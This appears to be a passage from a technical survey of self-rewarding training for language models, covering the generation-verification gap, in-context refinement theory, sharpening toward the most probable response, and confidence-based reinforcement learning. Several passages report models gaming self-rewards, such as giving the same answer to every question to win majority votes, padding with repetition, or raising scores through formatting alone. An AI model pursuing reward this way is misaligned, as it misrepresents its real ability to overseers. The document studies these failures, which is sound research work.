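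This experiment is only partly a test of self-reward, because the model gave all the scores during the loop but had learned to score from human rankings. It also ran only two rounds of DPO on one model, and Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off. Others have since used the term "self-rewarding" for loops that contain no judging prompt. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), for instance, proves guarantees for repeated rounds with log-probability as the reward. The term "self-improvement" is broader still. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, it can include outside verifiers and teacher models.

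### The generation-verification gap

A model that fails to correct its answers may still be able to choose among them. Suppose it gives 100 answers to one question, 75 of them correct, and on review flags 15 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The flags are somewhat informative because they cover 20% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Discarding the flagged answers raises accuracy from 75% to 80% (60 of 75). Rewriting them is riskier because 15 of the 25 were already correct. If 12 of the rewritten answers are correct, accuracy falls to 72%.

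Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains from selection. Let f be the model that generates responses and g the model that scores them. A weight function w turns each score into a weight, and the reweighted model is

f_w(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(score of y by g).

If J is the average true quality of a model's responses, the generation-verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f).

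In the example, w is 0 for flagged answers and 1 for the others, and the gap is 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05. If w is exp(score/β), f_w is the exact solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. When f and g are the same model, the gap is how much one round of a self-reward loop would gain if training copied the reweighted distribution perfectly.

For a single prompt, a little algebra gives another form of the gap. If u is the true quality of a response, the average quality after reweighting is E[wu]/E[w], where both averages are over the original model's responses. Subtracting E[u] gives

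gap = Cov(w, u)/E[w],

the covariance between weight and quality, divided by the average weight. The gap is positive when better responses tend to get more weight and negative when worse ones do. It is zero if all the responses are equally good, and also if they are all wrong. A judge that always gives the same score has no gap either, however sensible that score is.

A model that is already right 99% of the time can have a gap of at most 0.01. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides each prompt's improvement by the improvement still possible on that prompt and averages the results over prompts. In the example, the relative gap is 0.05/0.25, or 0.20.

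They took 128 responses to each question from open base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had the same model judge each response once. The judging prompts asked for a label of correct or incorrect, a score with a justification, or a comparison of two responses in a knockout tournament. On GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, the smallest models, including Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, had a positive gap with almost none of these prompts. These models solved a fair number of problems, but their judgments didn't pick out the correct responses. Medium and large models always had a positive gap when they wrote a justification, but the correct-or-incorrect label didn't produce one even for some models with 14 or 32 billion parameters.

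When the model wrote a justification and a score, the relative gap grew steadily with pre-training compute. Song and colleagues conjecture that it is linear in the logarithm of that compute, with a different slope for each model family. The absolute gap followed no such trend. Larger models therefore recovered a larger fraction of their remaining errors by selection, though their absolute gains can be smaller on tests they have nearly solved. When one model judged another, a more capable judge increased the gap and a more capable generator reduced it.

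For most models, the gap disappeared on information retrieval and on reasoning tasks beyond the model's own reasoning or planning ability. The covariance formula suggests why. A model that doesn't know a date has nothing to check its guesses against, so its scores don't indicate which guess is right. A better judge could fix this problem, but it would help little on a puzzle that the model almost never solves, because nearly every sample is wrong and even a perfect judge would have few correct answers to select.

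When the loop was repeated, the gap also fell to about zero within a few rounds, at a rate that didn't depend on the model's capacity, and the responses became less diverse. A later solver-verifier model describes this kind of decline mathematically.

Song and colleagues recommend measuring the gap rather than the change in accuracy after training. Fine-tuning can raise a benchmark score just by teaching the model the benchmark's answer format or changing the length of its responses, and neither requires a good judge. Measuring the gap mostly avoids this problem because it only involves selecting among existing responses. But the measurement requires correct labels, so researchers can't use it to decide whether to run a loop without them.

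### Refinement inside a forward pass

Refinement could in principle produce an answer better than any of the samples, which selection can't do. *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, May 2024) showed how a transformer with fixed weights might do this. The context contains earlier attempts at a task and their scores, and the network uses them to improve its answer in a single forward pass (one run of the input through its layers).

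To make the problem tractable, the analysis replaces text with vectors. The prompt is a vector x of length one, and the correct response is W*x for a matrix W* that the network is not given. Each attempt yᵢ is also a vector, possibly a very bad answer, and its score rᵢ is supposed to be higher the closer the attempt is to W*x. A separate model could learn from this context by adjusting its matrix W until its prediction Wx is close to the high-scoring attempts and further from the low-scoring ones. The theorem shows that a transformer can imitate this learning while its weights stay fixed.

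With two attempts, of which y₁ has the higher score, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that y₁ beats y₂ as

exp(−‖Wx − y₁‖²) / [exp(−‖Wx − y₁‖²) + exp(−‖Wx − y₂‖²)].

The ranking loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. One step of gradient descent on W, with step size η, moves the prediction by

2η(y₁ − β₁y₁ − β₂y₂),

where β₁ and β₂ are positive, sum to one, and are larger for the attempt nearer to the current prediction. The prediction moves towards the better attempt and away from a weighted average of both. If the current prediction is 0 and the attempts are 1 and −1, both weights are one half, and with η = 0.1 the prediction moves to 0.2. Further steps get smaller as it approaches 1, but they don't stop there, so if the correct answer is 1.2, the prediction can end up closer to it than either attempt was.

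A transformer layer has two parts, and the construction uses each for a different job:

- **Softmax attention** forms a weighted average of the items in the context. With large enough weights it can put nearly everything on the attempt with the highest score, which supplies y₁. Linear attention, a simpler variant without the softmax, has difficulty comparing scores in this way.
- **Multiple heads** are attention operations that run side by side. One head supplies y₁ and a second supplies the average β₁y₁ + β₂y₂, so a single layer with two heads can carry out the whole step for two attempts.
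- **Feed-forward layers** process each item separately. They become necessary with more than two items, where the loss ranks the best against all the others, then the second best against the rest, and so on. After attention has found the best item, the feed-forward layer masks it so that the next block of layers finds the second best.

For N items, including the network's initial guess, the construction needs N − 1 blocks with three heads each. The layers shift the responses in the context by the opposite amount rather than changing W itself. This is equivalent because the loss depends only on the differences between Wx and the responses.

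Wang and colleagues checked these requirements by training small networks on randomly generated tasks of the same form, each with up to 20 attempts. The standard network, which had 20 layers and three attention heads, made smaller errors as the context grew. It was less accurate than explicit gradient descent when there were few attempts and slightly more accurate when there were more, for example 14. A network with five layers did much worse, but adding layers beyond 15 helped little. Single-head networks struggled, using more than three heads made little difference, and networks with linear attention or without feed-forward layers largely failed.

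The mechanism fails when the scores are wrong, because it has no other information about which attempt is better. If the two scores in the numerical example are swapped, the same step moves the prediction to −0.2, away from the correct answer, and more layers would move it further. In the synthetic tests, replacing a growing share of the scores with random numbers made the error much larger. The same happened with explicit gradient descent, so the problem was in the data and a better optimiser wouldn't have fixed it.

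Experiments with language models are consistent with this. On questions that test for social bias, two 7-billion-parameter models usually gave less biased answers after checking their first answers. For one of them, Vicuna, the gain was larger in the categories where its checks were more accurate. With correct criticism, the answers improved for up to three rounds, but with the model's own criticism they began to get worse after about one round. Wang and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce harmful text. Vicuna recognised harmful responses almost perfectly, and checking reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 95% to 1%. Jailbreaks are a favourable case for self-correction because harmful text is easy to recognise and a refusal is enough to correct it, whereas errors in proofs are hard to find and fix.

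The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The synthetic experiments are some evidence that training can, but those networks were trained on this exact task, whereas a language model is trained to predict text. A trained network could also match the error of gradient descent while computing something else. Because the scores are part of the input, the theorem doesn't show whether a model could produce accurate ones. Nor does it show what representations a model would develop if it were then trained on its refined answers, since the weights never change during refinement.

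## Log-probability as the self-reward (December 2024)

Prompted judgements are hard to analyse mathematically, so Huang and colleagues based their 2024 theory of sharpening on log-probability. The theory's target is y\*(x), the base model's most probable response to the prompt x. The theorems give how many samples a loop needs before the trained model reliably produces y\*(x). The evidence that y\*(x) is a good response comes from experiments, not from the theorems.

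### Why the most probable response is hard to find

In the two-token example from the first section, y\* has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, returns a different response with probability 0.30. With a vocabulary of V tokens and responses of length H, there are V^H candidates to search.

Huang and colleagues prove that finding a model's most probable response is NP-hard by encoding max-cut, a known hard problem, in a small model. Max-cut is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The model assigns each point to a group by generating a +1 or −1 with a coin flip, so sampling from it is easy. The next token is more likely to be +1 if more links run between the groups, and the final token is nearly certain after a +1 but a coin flip after a −1. The most probable response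 therefore begins with a best possible division, so a fast method for finding that response would also solve max-cut.

Greedy decoding is guaranteed to find y\* once y\* has more than half of the probability. Any prefix of y\* is at least as probable as y\* itself, so each token of y\* then has a conditional probability above one half and is the most probable next token. In the example, the probability of y\* has to rise from 0.36 to above 0.5. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of β = 1/3 would achieve this, because it raises the probabilities to the fourth power and renormalizes them, which gives y\* about 0.51. Fine-tuning on the more probable of two samples would also work, because at least one of the two is y\* with probability 1 − 0.64² = 0.59.

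### Sharpened models and coverage

A model π̂ is (ε, δ)-sharpened if

P[π̂(y\*(x) | x) ≥ 1 − δ] ≥ 1 − ε,

where the outer probability is over prompts x drawn from a fixed distribution μ. In other words, the model gives y\* at least 1 − δ of the probability on all but a fraction ε of prompts. A (0.05, 0.4)-sharpened model, for instance, produces y\* at least 60% of the time on at least 95% of prompts, and greedy decoding then recovers y\* on all of those prompts. For this reason, Huang and colleagues care little about making δ much smaller than one half.

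The paper's sample-and-evaluate framework measures a training algorithm's efficiency by the number of responses it draws. The algorithm can't inspect the base model's weights. It draws n prompts from μ and N responses to each prompt, for a total of m = n · N responses, and learns the probability of each response. Counting samples instead of computing time makes it possible to prove a lower bound on the number of samples any algorithm needs.

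The number of samples needed depends on how likely the base model is to produce y\*. Best-of-N returns y\* whenever it is among the N samples, because no other response has a higher score. If y\* has probability 0.02, N independent samples all miss it with probability 0.98^N. Fifty samples therefore include it 64% of the time, and 149 are enough for a 95% chance. A simpler bound in the paper, log(1/ρ)/π_base(y\* | x) samples for a failure probability of ρ, gives 150.

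For a single prompt, the average wait until y\* appears is one divided by its probability. The coverage coefficient averages this wait over prompts:

C_cov = E[1/π_base(y\*(x) | x)].

A few difficult prompts can dominate C_cov. If y\* has probability 0.5 on 90% of prompts and 0.001 on the rest, C_cov is about 102, although the average probability of y\* is 0.45.

Taken literally, C_cov is enormous for long responses. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so it would take more than a billion samples on average to produce it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the coefficient may still be small in practice, because studies of repeated sampling usually find a correct answer within a modest number of samples. But many different derivations can reach the same correct answer, while C_cov refers to one exact text. Huang and colleagues also prove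 versions of their theorems in which any response counts if its probability is within a chosen factor of the maximum, which helps if many responses are nearly as probable as y\*.

The theory takes the base model's coverage as given. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) partly explains where that coverage comes from. It proves that next-token training can produce a model that covers the training distribution well, even when the average prediction loss is too large to guarantee anything useful. However, this result applies to responses typical of the training data, and a model's most probable response may not be typical.

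### How many samples the selecting version needs

For a worst-case choice of models, any algorithm in the sample-and-evaluate framework that gets y\* above one half on a fraction 1 − ε of prompts needs at least on the order of

C · log|Π| / [ε² · (1 + log(C/ε))]

samples. Here C is a limit on the coverage coefficient and Π is the model class, meaning the set of distributions that the network being trained can represent. The logarithm of its size measures how much there is to learn.

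The proof uses one easy prompt and d hard ones. The easy prompt comes up most of the time and has a single possible response. Each hard prompt has M responses, one with probability 2/M and the others with about 1/M each. An algorithm can't identify the likeliest response until it draws it, so it needs on the order of M samples for each hard prompt. The hard prompts together come up with probability roughly ε, so M can be as large as C/ε before the average number of draws needed to get a prompt's likeliest response exceeds C. This accounts for one factor of 1/ε. The other arises because an algorithm that draws the same number of responses for every prompt it receives uses nearly all of them on the easy one.

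The selecting version of the loop, which fine-tunes on the most probable of N samples, comes close to this limit. Let N = N\* · log(2/δ). With probability at least 1 − ρ, the fraction of prompts on which the trained model gives y\* no more than 1 − δ is at most a constant times

log(|Π|/ρ)/(δn) + C_cov/N\*.

The first term is the error from training on only n prompts. The second is the error from prompts where N samples were too few to find y\*. Reducing each term to about ε takes about C_cov · log(|Π|/ρ) · log(1/δ)/(δε²) samples in total, which matches the lower bound except for the dependence on δ and some logarithmic factors.

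These formulas describe how data requirements grow, but they are useless for estimating how much data a real run needs. With C_cov = 50, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.25, N is about 1,000 before multiplying by the unknown constant. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has a log|Π| of up to 11 billion, so the bound would require more than 11 billion prompts, but fine-tuning works with far fewer.

An adaptive version draws fewer samples on easy prompts. It stops once the number of responses times the highest probability seen so far reaches log(2/δ). For δ = 0.1 this threshold is about 3, so the algorithm stops after 6 samples if the most probable response has probability 0.5, and after 150 if it has probability 0.02. No response can be more probable than y\*, so the algorithm never stops before y\* has had a good chance to appear. Huang and colleagues prove that this reduces the number of samples needed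 from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε, and that no adaptive algorithm can improve on the 1/ε dependence.

### Training on pairs of responses

Their second algorithm is a form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It draws two responses, y and y′, to each prompt and minimises the sum over all pairs of

(β log [π(y | x)/π_base(y | x)] − β log [π(y′ | x)/π_base(y′ | x)] − [log π_base(y | x) − log π_base(y′ | x)])².

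This resembles DPO, which the self-rewarding experiment with Llama 2 used, but ordinary DPO considers only which response won. Here the model has to match the size of the difference between the scores, so a near-tie produces only a small change. If the fit is perfect, the result is the exact optimum from the first section, π_base raised to the power 1 + 1/β.

The guarantee requires y\* to be at least 1 + γ times as probable as every other response. In the two-token example, the margin γ is 0.2, because 0.36/0.30 = 1.2. If two responses instead have probabilities of 0.301 and 0.300, their log-probabilities differ by only about 0.003, so a model that always gives the second response earns almost the maximum reward without being sharpened at all. The selecting version doesn't have this problem, because once both responses are among the samples, it selects the more probable one however small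 the difference.

The required number of samples grows as 1/γ², so going from the first margin to the second multiplies it by 3,600. It also grows as 1/δ² and 1/ε². It contains a larger coefficient in place of C_cov. This coefficient limits how far any model in the class, not only the optimal one, can move away from the base model's responses. Huang and colleagues think that a more cautious algorithm could remove this stronger requirement. The selecting version therefore has the better theoretical guarantee, although it needs many responses per prompt and the pairwise version needs two.

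### Exploration

Both algorithms learn only from responses that the base model happens to produce. If y\* is only slightly more probable than the alternatives, C_cov can be almost as large as the number of possible responses, which grows exponentially with length. Huang and colleagues avoid this cost for some model classes by adapting an algorithm called XPO (exploratory preference optimisation), which works in rounds:

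1. It draws a prompt, one response from the current model and one from the base model.
2. It adds the pair to its data, along with the probability that the base model gives each response.
3. It refits the model to all the pairs collected so far, using the squared loss above and a bonus for making the base model's responses less probable.

The bonus leads the model to try responses that the base model rarely produces. The number of samples now depends on the "sequential extrapolation coefficient" instead of C_cov. This coefficient measures how wrong a model can still be about a new pair after fitting all the earlier ones, and it is small if a few responses reveal a lot about the rest. The margin condition still applies.

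In a linear softmax model, this coefficient is roughly d, the number of features. Such a model has the form

π_θ(y | x) ∝ exp(⟨φ(x, y), θ⟩),

where φ(x, y) is a fixed list of d features of the response, θ is a list of d weights, and the brackets multiply them pairwise and add up the results. In one example, the features of each response are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius one. The number of points grows exponentially with d, and θ equals the coordinates of y\*. The weighted sum is 1 for y\* and at least −1 for every other response, so y\* is at most e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as any of them, and its probability is exponentially small. Best-of-N therefore needs a number of samples exponential in d. XPO needs only a polynomial number.

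The advantage arises because, in this class, the log-probability of a response is its weighted sum minus a constant shared by all responses to the prompt. The probabilities of d + 1 suitable responses are then enough to solve for θ with linear equations, even if y\* is not among them. Huang and colleagues call the example "quite stylized" and note that anyone who knew θ could sharpen the model by rescaling it. A transformer's log-probabilities are not a linear function of a few known features, so the example doesn't show that exploration would find rare high-probability responses in a language model.

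### Experiments with best-of-50 sampling

Huang and colleagues tested seven models: four from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-3.5. The six tasks were MATH, GSM8K, ProntoQA (logic puzzles with true-or-false answers), and college biology, physics and chemistry questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU. For each question, they sampled 50 responses at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unadjusted, and kept the one with the highest log-probability. They also tried choosing by log-probability divided by length and by majority vote.

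With plain log-probability, best-of-50 was more accurate than a single random sample for every combination of model and task. Greedy decoding is a harder baseline to beat, and the table summarises how best-of-50 compares with it across all 42 combinations. Changes are given as percentages of the greedy accuracy, so a rise from 50% to 55% counts as +10%.

| Self-reward | Combinations that improved | Median change | Largest fall | Largest gain |
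|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 24 of 42 | +1.6% | −14.9% | +126.7% |
| Log-probability divided by length | 32 of 42 | +3.1% | −12.7% | +79.3% |
| Majority vote | 40 of 42 | +10.8% | −14.4% | +99.3% |

The score that the theorems cover therefore did worst, and helped only slightly more often than it hurt. Its largest gain was for Llama-3.2-3B on physics, where accuracy rose from 14.7% with greedy decoding to about 33%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the 14.7% probably reflects some problem with the output format as well as with physics. Mistral-7B's improvement on MATH, from 23% to 29%, is better evidence for sharpening, although a majority vote over the same number of samples reached about 40%.

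In every combination, at least one of the 50 responses was correct for more than 80% of the questions. This is informative for MATH, where a random guess is unlikely to be right, but it means little for the true-or-false and four-option tests, because 50 random guesses would nearly always include the right answer.

Correct responses also tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones in the four combinations that Huang and colleagues plotted, though the difference was less clear on ProntoQA. However, these plots pool responses to different questions. Easy questions may have both shorter, more predictable answers and more correct ones, which would produce the same pattern even if log-probability couldn't separate right from wrong answers to any single question. The best-of-50 results avoid this problem because they only compare responses to the same question.

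Next, they fine-tuned two models on their own most probable responses out of 50. They chose four combinations for which best-of-50 sampling had looked promising. The trained models answered by sampling at temperature 1. The changes below are relative to greedy decoding from the original model.

| Model and task | Change in accuracy | Change in average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini, MATH | +19.2% ± 2.4 | +48.3 |
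| Phi-3.5-Mini, GSM8K | +1.8% ± 0.6 | +1.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, ProntoQA | +12.5% ± 1.1 | +5.6 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | +8.9% ± 5.6 | +5.7 |

Each figure averages the best checkpoints from three runs, which biases the results in the method's favour. For Mistral-7B, accuracy first dropped sharply, and recovering took about 90% of the training steps. Huang and colleagues suspect that poorly tuned training settings caused the drop. For Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH, training on the best of 50 samples worked somewhat better than training on the best of 10 or 25, as the theory predicts. The results show that training can store some of the benefit of repeated sampling in the weights, but they come from favourable cases.

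Huang and colleagues put the experiments and the linear softmax result in the main text of their December 2024 preprint. They moved both to appendices in the version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, but the main theorems and results are the same.

### When more samples make the answer worse

Accuracy usually levelled off after 10 or 20 samples, but for some combinations it fell as N grew. Huang and colleagues give two reasons.

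The first is that the base model performs poorly on the task, so its log-probabilities are a poor guide to which responses are correct. The paper's example is Llama-3.2-3B, but low accuracy alone doesn't explain that model's results. Best-of-50 lowered its accuracy on MATH, GSM8K and biology, where greedy decoding got between 58% and 77% right, and raised it on physics, where greedy decoding did worst. Mistral-7B had the lowest greedy accuracy of all seven models on MATH and GSM8K, and gained the most from sampling on both. The effect of sampling depends on whether the score tends to be higher for correct responses than for incorrect ones to the same question, which can be true of a weak model even when it isn't true of a stronger one.

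A larger N makes errors in the score more damaging because it gives best-of-N more chances to find a response that the score overrates. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves this for rewards in general. If the scores have a typical error of s, best-of-N can fall short of the best policy by at least about 0.17 × √N × s in some cases, so quadrupling N doubles this minimum loss. An overrated response with a probability of only 3/N is enough to cause this loss, since N samples include it 95% of the time.

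The second reason is that log-probability favours short responses. Suppose a model can give a direct answer of 5 tokens with probability 0.7 each, or a worked solution of 100 tokens with probability 0.97 each. Their log-probabilities are −1.8 and −3.0, so the direct answer scores higher, even though each token in the solution was more probable. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one skips the reasoning. This happened to GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, where best-of-50 reduced accuracy from 70.3% to about 62%. Dividing log-probability by length brought accuracy back to about 71%.

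Researchers in machine translation had met the same bias years earlier. They usually used beam search, which keeps the b most probable partial outputs at each step, while greedy decoding keeps one. As *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) explains, increasing b makes the search better at finding short sentences with high probability, so the output gets shorter. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) computed the most probable output exactly for every sentence in a standard English–German test set. For more than half of the sentences, it was the empty translation. Even with b = 100, beam search usually failed to find the most probable output, and the translations were usable only because of these failures.

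Perfect sharpening would have taught that translation model to output nothing for most sentences. Current language models may not have this fault to the same degree. But 50 samples are a weak search too, so an improvement with best-of-50 may only show that moving part of the way towards y\* helps, not that y\* itself is a good response.

Dividing by length corrects much of the bias, but it has no theoretical guarantee here and introduces another bias, because predictable filler raises a response's average log-probability. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of text-generation methods, describes dividing by length as a heuristic that doesn't fully prevent translation quality from declining at the largest beam sizes.

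### What the theorems take as given

The guarantees assume that the model class Π contains the distribution the loop is trying to learn. For the selecting version, this is the distribution of the best of N samples. Huang and colleagues show that the assumption can fail even for a linear softmax model that writes two tokens. In their example, the first tokens 1 and 2 have identical features, so the model must give them equal probability whatever its weights are. After a 1, the second token is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary. After a 2, it is almost certain to be a 1. The most probable response is therefore "2, 1". Best-of-N sampling can select this response at inference time, but training on the selected responses cannot raise its probability above one half, because the model's first token is always as likely to be a 1 as a 2.

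This example is the closest the theory comes to addressing representations. Sharpening fails here because the features don't distinguish two openings that lead to very different continuations. A neural network might learn to distinguish them during training, but the theorems don't establish whether it does. They describe the network only by the distributions it can express, using quantities such as log|Π| and the sequential extrapolation coefficient, and they assume that training finds the best fit among those distributions.

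The theorems also cover only computation done in parallel, such as drawing 50 samples and picking one. Training can teach a model to give the response it would have picked immediately. But Huang and colleagues cite other work showing that a model can't in general learn to skip step-by-step reasoning in this way, so a sharpened model may still need to write out its derivation. The bias towards short responses therefore affects more than style, because it could remove steps the model needs.

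The largest assumption is that high probability indicates quality, and the proofs also hold for a base model whose most probable responses are all wrong. The guarantee extends to new prompts from the same distribution, but the target is still whatever response the base model scores highest. The guarantee therefore doesn't explain why PaLM's majority votes improved in the 2022 experiment.

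## Training on the model's own confidence (2025–2026)

In 2025, several research groups began using a model's own confidence as the reward in reinforcement learning. These methods recomputed the confidence scores during training, so each update also changed the rewards used for the next one. Accuracy usually rose at first, sometimes as much as it did when the reward was based on correct answers, but in most long runs it later fell.

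### Four rewards and their first results

The usual training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to each prompt and converts each response's reward r into an advantage, which sets how far training raises or lowers that response's probability:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The division removes the scale of the rewards. Two responses with scores of 20.0 and 20.1 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1. If every response in the group has the same score, the advantages are all zero and the reward has no effect.

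| Self-reward | Formula | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/L) Σₜ KL(U ‖ πₜ) | Intuitor |
| Negative token entropy | −(1/L) Σₜ H(πₜ) | RENT |
| Log-probability | Σₜ log πₜ(yₜ), often divided by L | EM-RL |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the commonest of N samples, otherwise 0 | TTRL |

Here L is the number of tokens in the response, πₜ is the model's distribution for token t given everything before it, U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, and H is entropy.

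Self-certainty mostly measures how low the model sets the probabilities of unlikely tokens. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a self-certainty of 2.08, while 0.5, 0.498, 0.001 and 0.001 give 2.42. The second distribution scores higher even though it is split almost evenly between two tokens and has four times the entropy. Self-certainty and token entropy also depend only on the model's distribution over next tokens, not on which token it picks. Two responses that differ only in their last token therefore get the same score, even if one of those tokens had probability 0.99 and the other 0.01.

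In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) used self-certainty as the only reward, partly because earlier work had found it less biased towards long text than entropy. They reported that their method, Intuitor, matched GRPO trained with correct answers on mathematics and transferred better to programming. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded low token entropy and reported gains on five benchmarks with Qwen, Mistral and Llama models. Accuracy correlated most strongly with low entropy near the end of the reasoning, especially in the final answer.

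Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, tried token entropy and log-probability as training signals. With a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters, they reported results comparable to or better than reinforcement learning on 60,000 labelled examples. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained on the test questions without their answers, using the majority vote among the model's own answers instead. In a later comparison by He and colleagues, 68.1% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single answers were correct after this training, compared with 50.8% for a majority vote over 1,024 samples before it.

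These are mostly the inventors' own results. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, reran Intuitor and TTRL under common settings and averaged accuracy over 12 tests of mathematics and science:

| Model | Before training | Intuitor | TTRL | GRPO with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
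| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 43.7 | 43.8 |

Training on the majority vote scored within about half a point of training on correct answers on all three models. However, the table reports each method at its best checkpoint on validation questions, and finding that checkpoint requires labels.

### Sharpening without training

If these gains come from sharpening, they should be possible without changing any weights. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by drawing responses from the base model's distribution raised to a power α. With α = 1 + 1/β, this distribution is the optimum for the log-probability reward from the first section.

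Lowering the sampling temperature has a different effect, because it raises the probabilities to a power one token at a time. In the two-token example, responses start with A 60% of the time and B 40%. Raising each token's probabilities to the fourth power increases A's share to about 84%. Raising the probabilities of whole responses to the fourth power instead gives B a 51% share, because B's most likely response is more probable than either of A's.

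Calculating the power distribution exactly would mean summing over every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their algorithm repeatedly rewrites a response from a random point, then keeps either the old or the new version, favouring the one more probable under the base model. They reported that on tests of mathematics, programming and science, this nearly matched and sometimes beat reinforcement learning that used correct answers, and produced more diverse samples.

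This is cleaner evidence for sharpening than a training run, because without weight updates the model can't carry anything from one question to the next. The base model evidently gave many good responses a higher probability than ordinary sampling would suggest. The method can't collapse, because its score never changes. However, each answer takes far more computation.

### Accuracy rises and then falls

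Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that training on majority-vote answers could match training on correct answers for a while. Later, the model could earn the full reward by giving the same final answer to every question, since identical answers always agree.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, found a similar decline with the other three rewards. They trained on 7,500 problems from MATH, with eight responses to each. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, changed as follows:

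| Model | Start | 20 steps | 40 steps | 60 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |

The instruction-tuned model got worse from the start, while the mathematics model was still improving at the end. Among other exceptions, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 78.8% over the 80 steps with token entropy as the reward.

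Zhang and colleagues also prove that all three rewards reduce entropy, under simplifying assumptions. For a small update, the change in entropy is approximately the negative of the covariance between each response's log-probability and the change in its logit. If the reward is log-probability, the logits rise most for the responses that were already most probable, so the covariance is positive and entropy falls. The proofs for self-certainty and log-probability assume that every response has its own adjustable logit, so training on one prompt cannot affect the responses to another.

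He and colleagues ran longer experiments, mostly with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Majority-vote training initially matched or beat training on correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the vote reward kept rising. For five different rewards, they varied the temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples, and performance eventually declined in nearly every setting. Majority-vote training collapsed sooner with more samples per question. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, but lasted a full pass through the dataset with 8. A KL penalty delayed the decline by only about 40 steps, and the most stable combination of settings lasted around 1,000 steps.

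How training failed depended on the reward. With raw probability, responses became very short. With average entropy or average log-probability, the model padded its responses with predictable repetition. Performance declined more slowly with majority vote and self-certainty.

Training on self-certainty can also fail. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80, while validation accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero. In one response late in training, the model listed and rechecked the divisors of 284 but left out 142, although it had already calculated that 284/2 = 142. That response had higher self-certainty than the best checkpoint's response.

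### How much of the gain comes from the reward

As Song and colleagues had warned, a model can score higher on a benchmark without solving more problems. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Qwen2.5-3B's answers on MATH500 were correct and, separately, whether they were in the required format:

| Training steps | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
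| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

(The paper gives the last total as 235, which is the number of wrong answers.) In the first 20 steps, the score rose by 28 questions entirely because of formatting, while the model solved two fewer. By step 40, the model had lost real ability as well.

A limit of 3,072 tokens per response caused part of the formatting problem. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B correctly calculated a product of eight sines as 9/256, then started checking it another way and ran out of tokens. After 40 steps of training on token entropy, it gave a short derivation and a properly formatted answer. By step 80 it was making careless errors. On another problem, it added 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x and got −5x instead of −13x.

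Zhang and colleagues also counted words such as "but", "wait" and "check", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. The frequency of these words in Qwen3-1.7B's responses fell by more than a third over 80 steps of self-certainty training. The researchers conclude that training first corrects the model's underconfidence and then makes it overconfident. This conclusion fits the examples, but they didn't test whether losing these words causes the errors.

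A reward that carries no information can also raise scores. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and reported a gain of about 21 points on MATH500. Rewards based on majority votes gave about 27 points, only about 6 more than random rewards, and rewards based on correct answers gave about 29. Shao and colleagues traced the effect of random rewards to GRPO's limit on the size of updates, which favours what the model already tends to do. For this model, that includes reasoning in code, which works well on mathematics problems.

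Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly reported in *One-shot Entropy Minimization* that one unlabelled question and ten training steps could produce gains comparable to those from reinforcement learning on thousands of examples. A model seems unlikely to learn much mathematics from one question without its answer.
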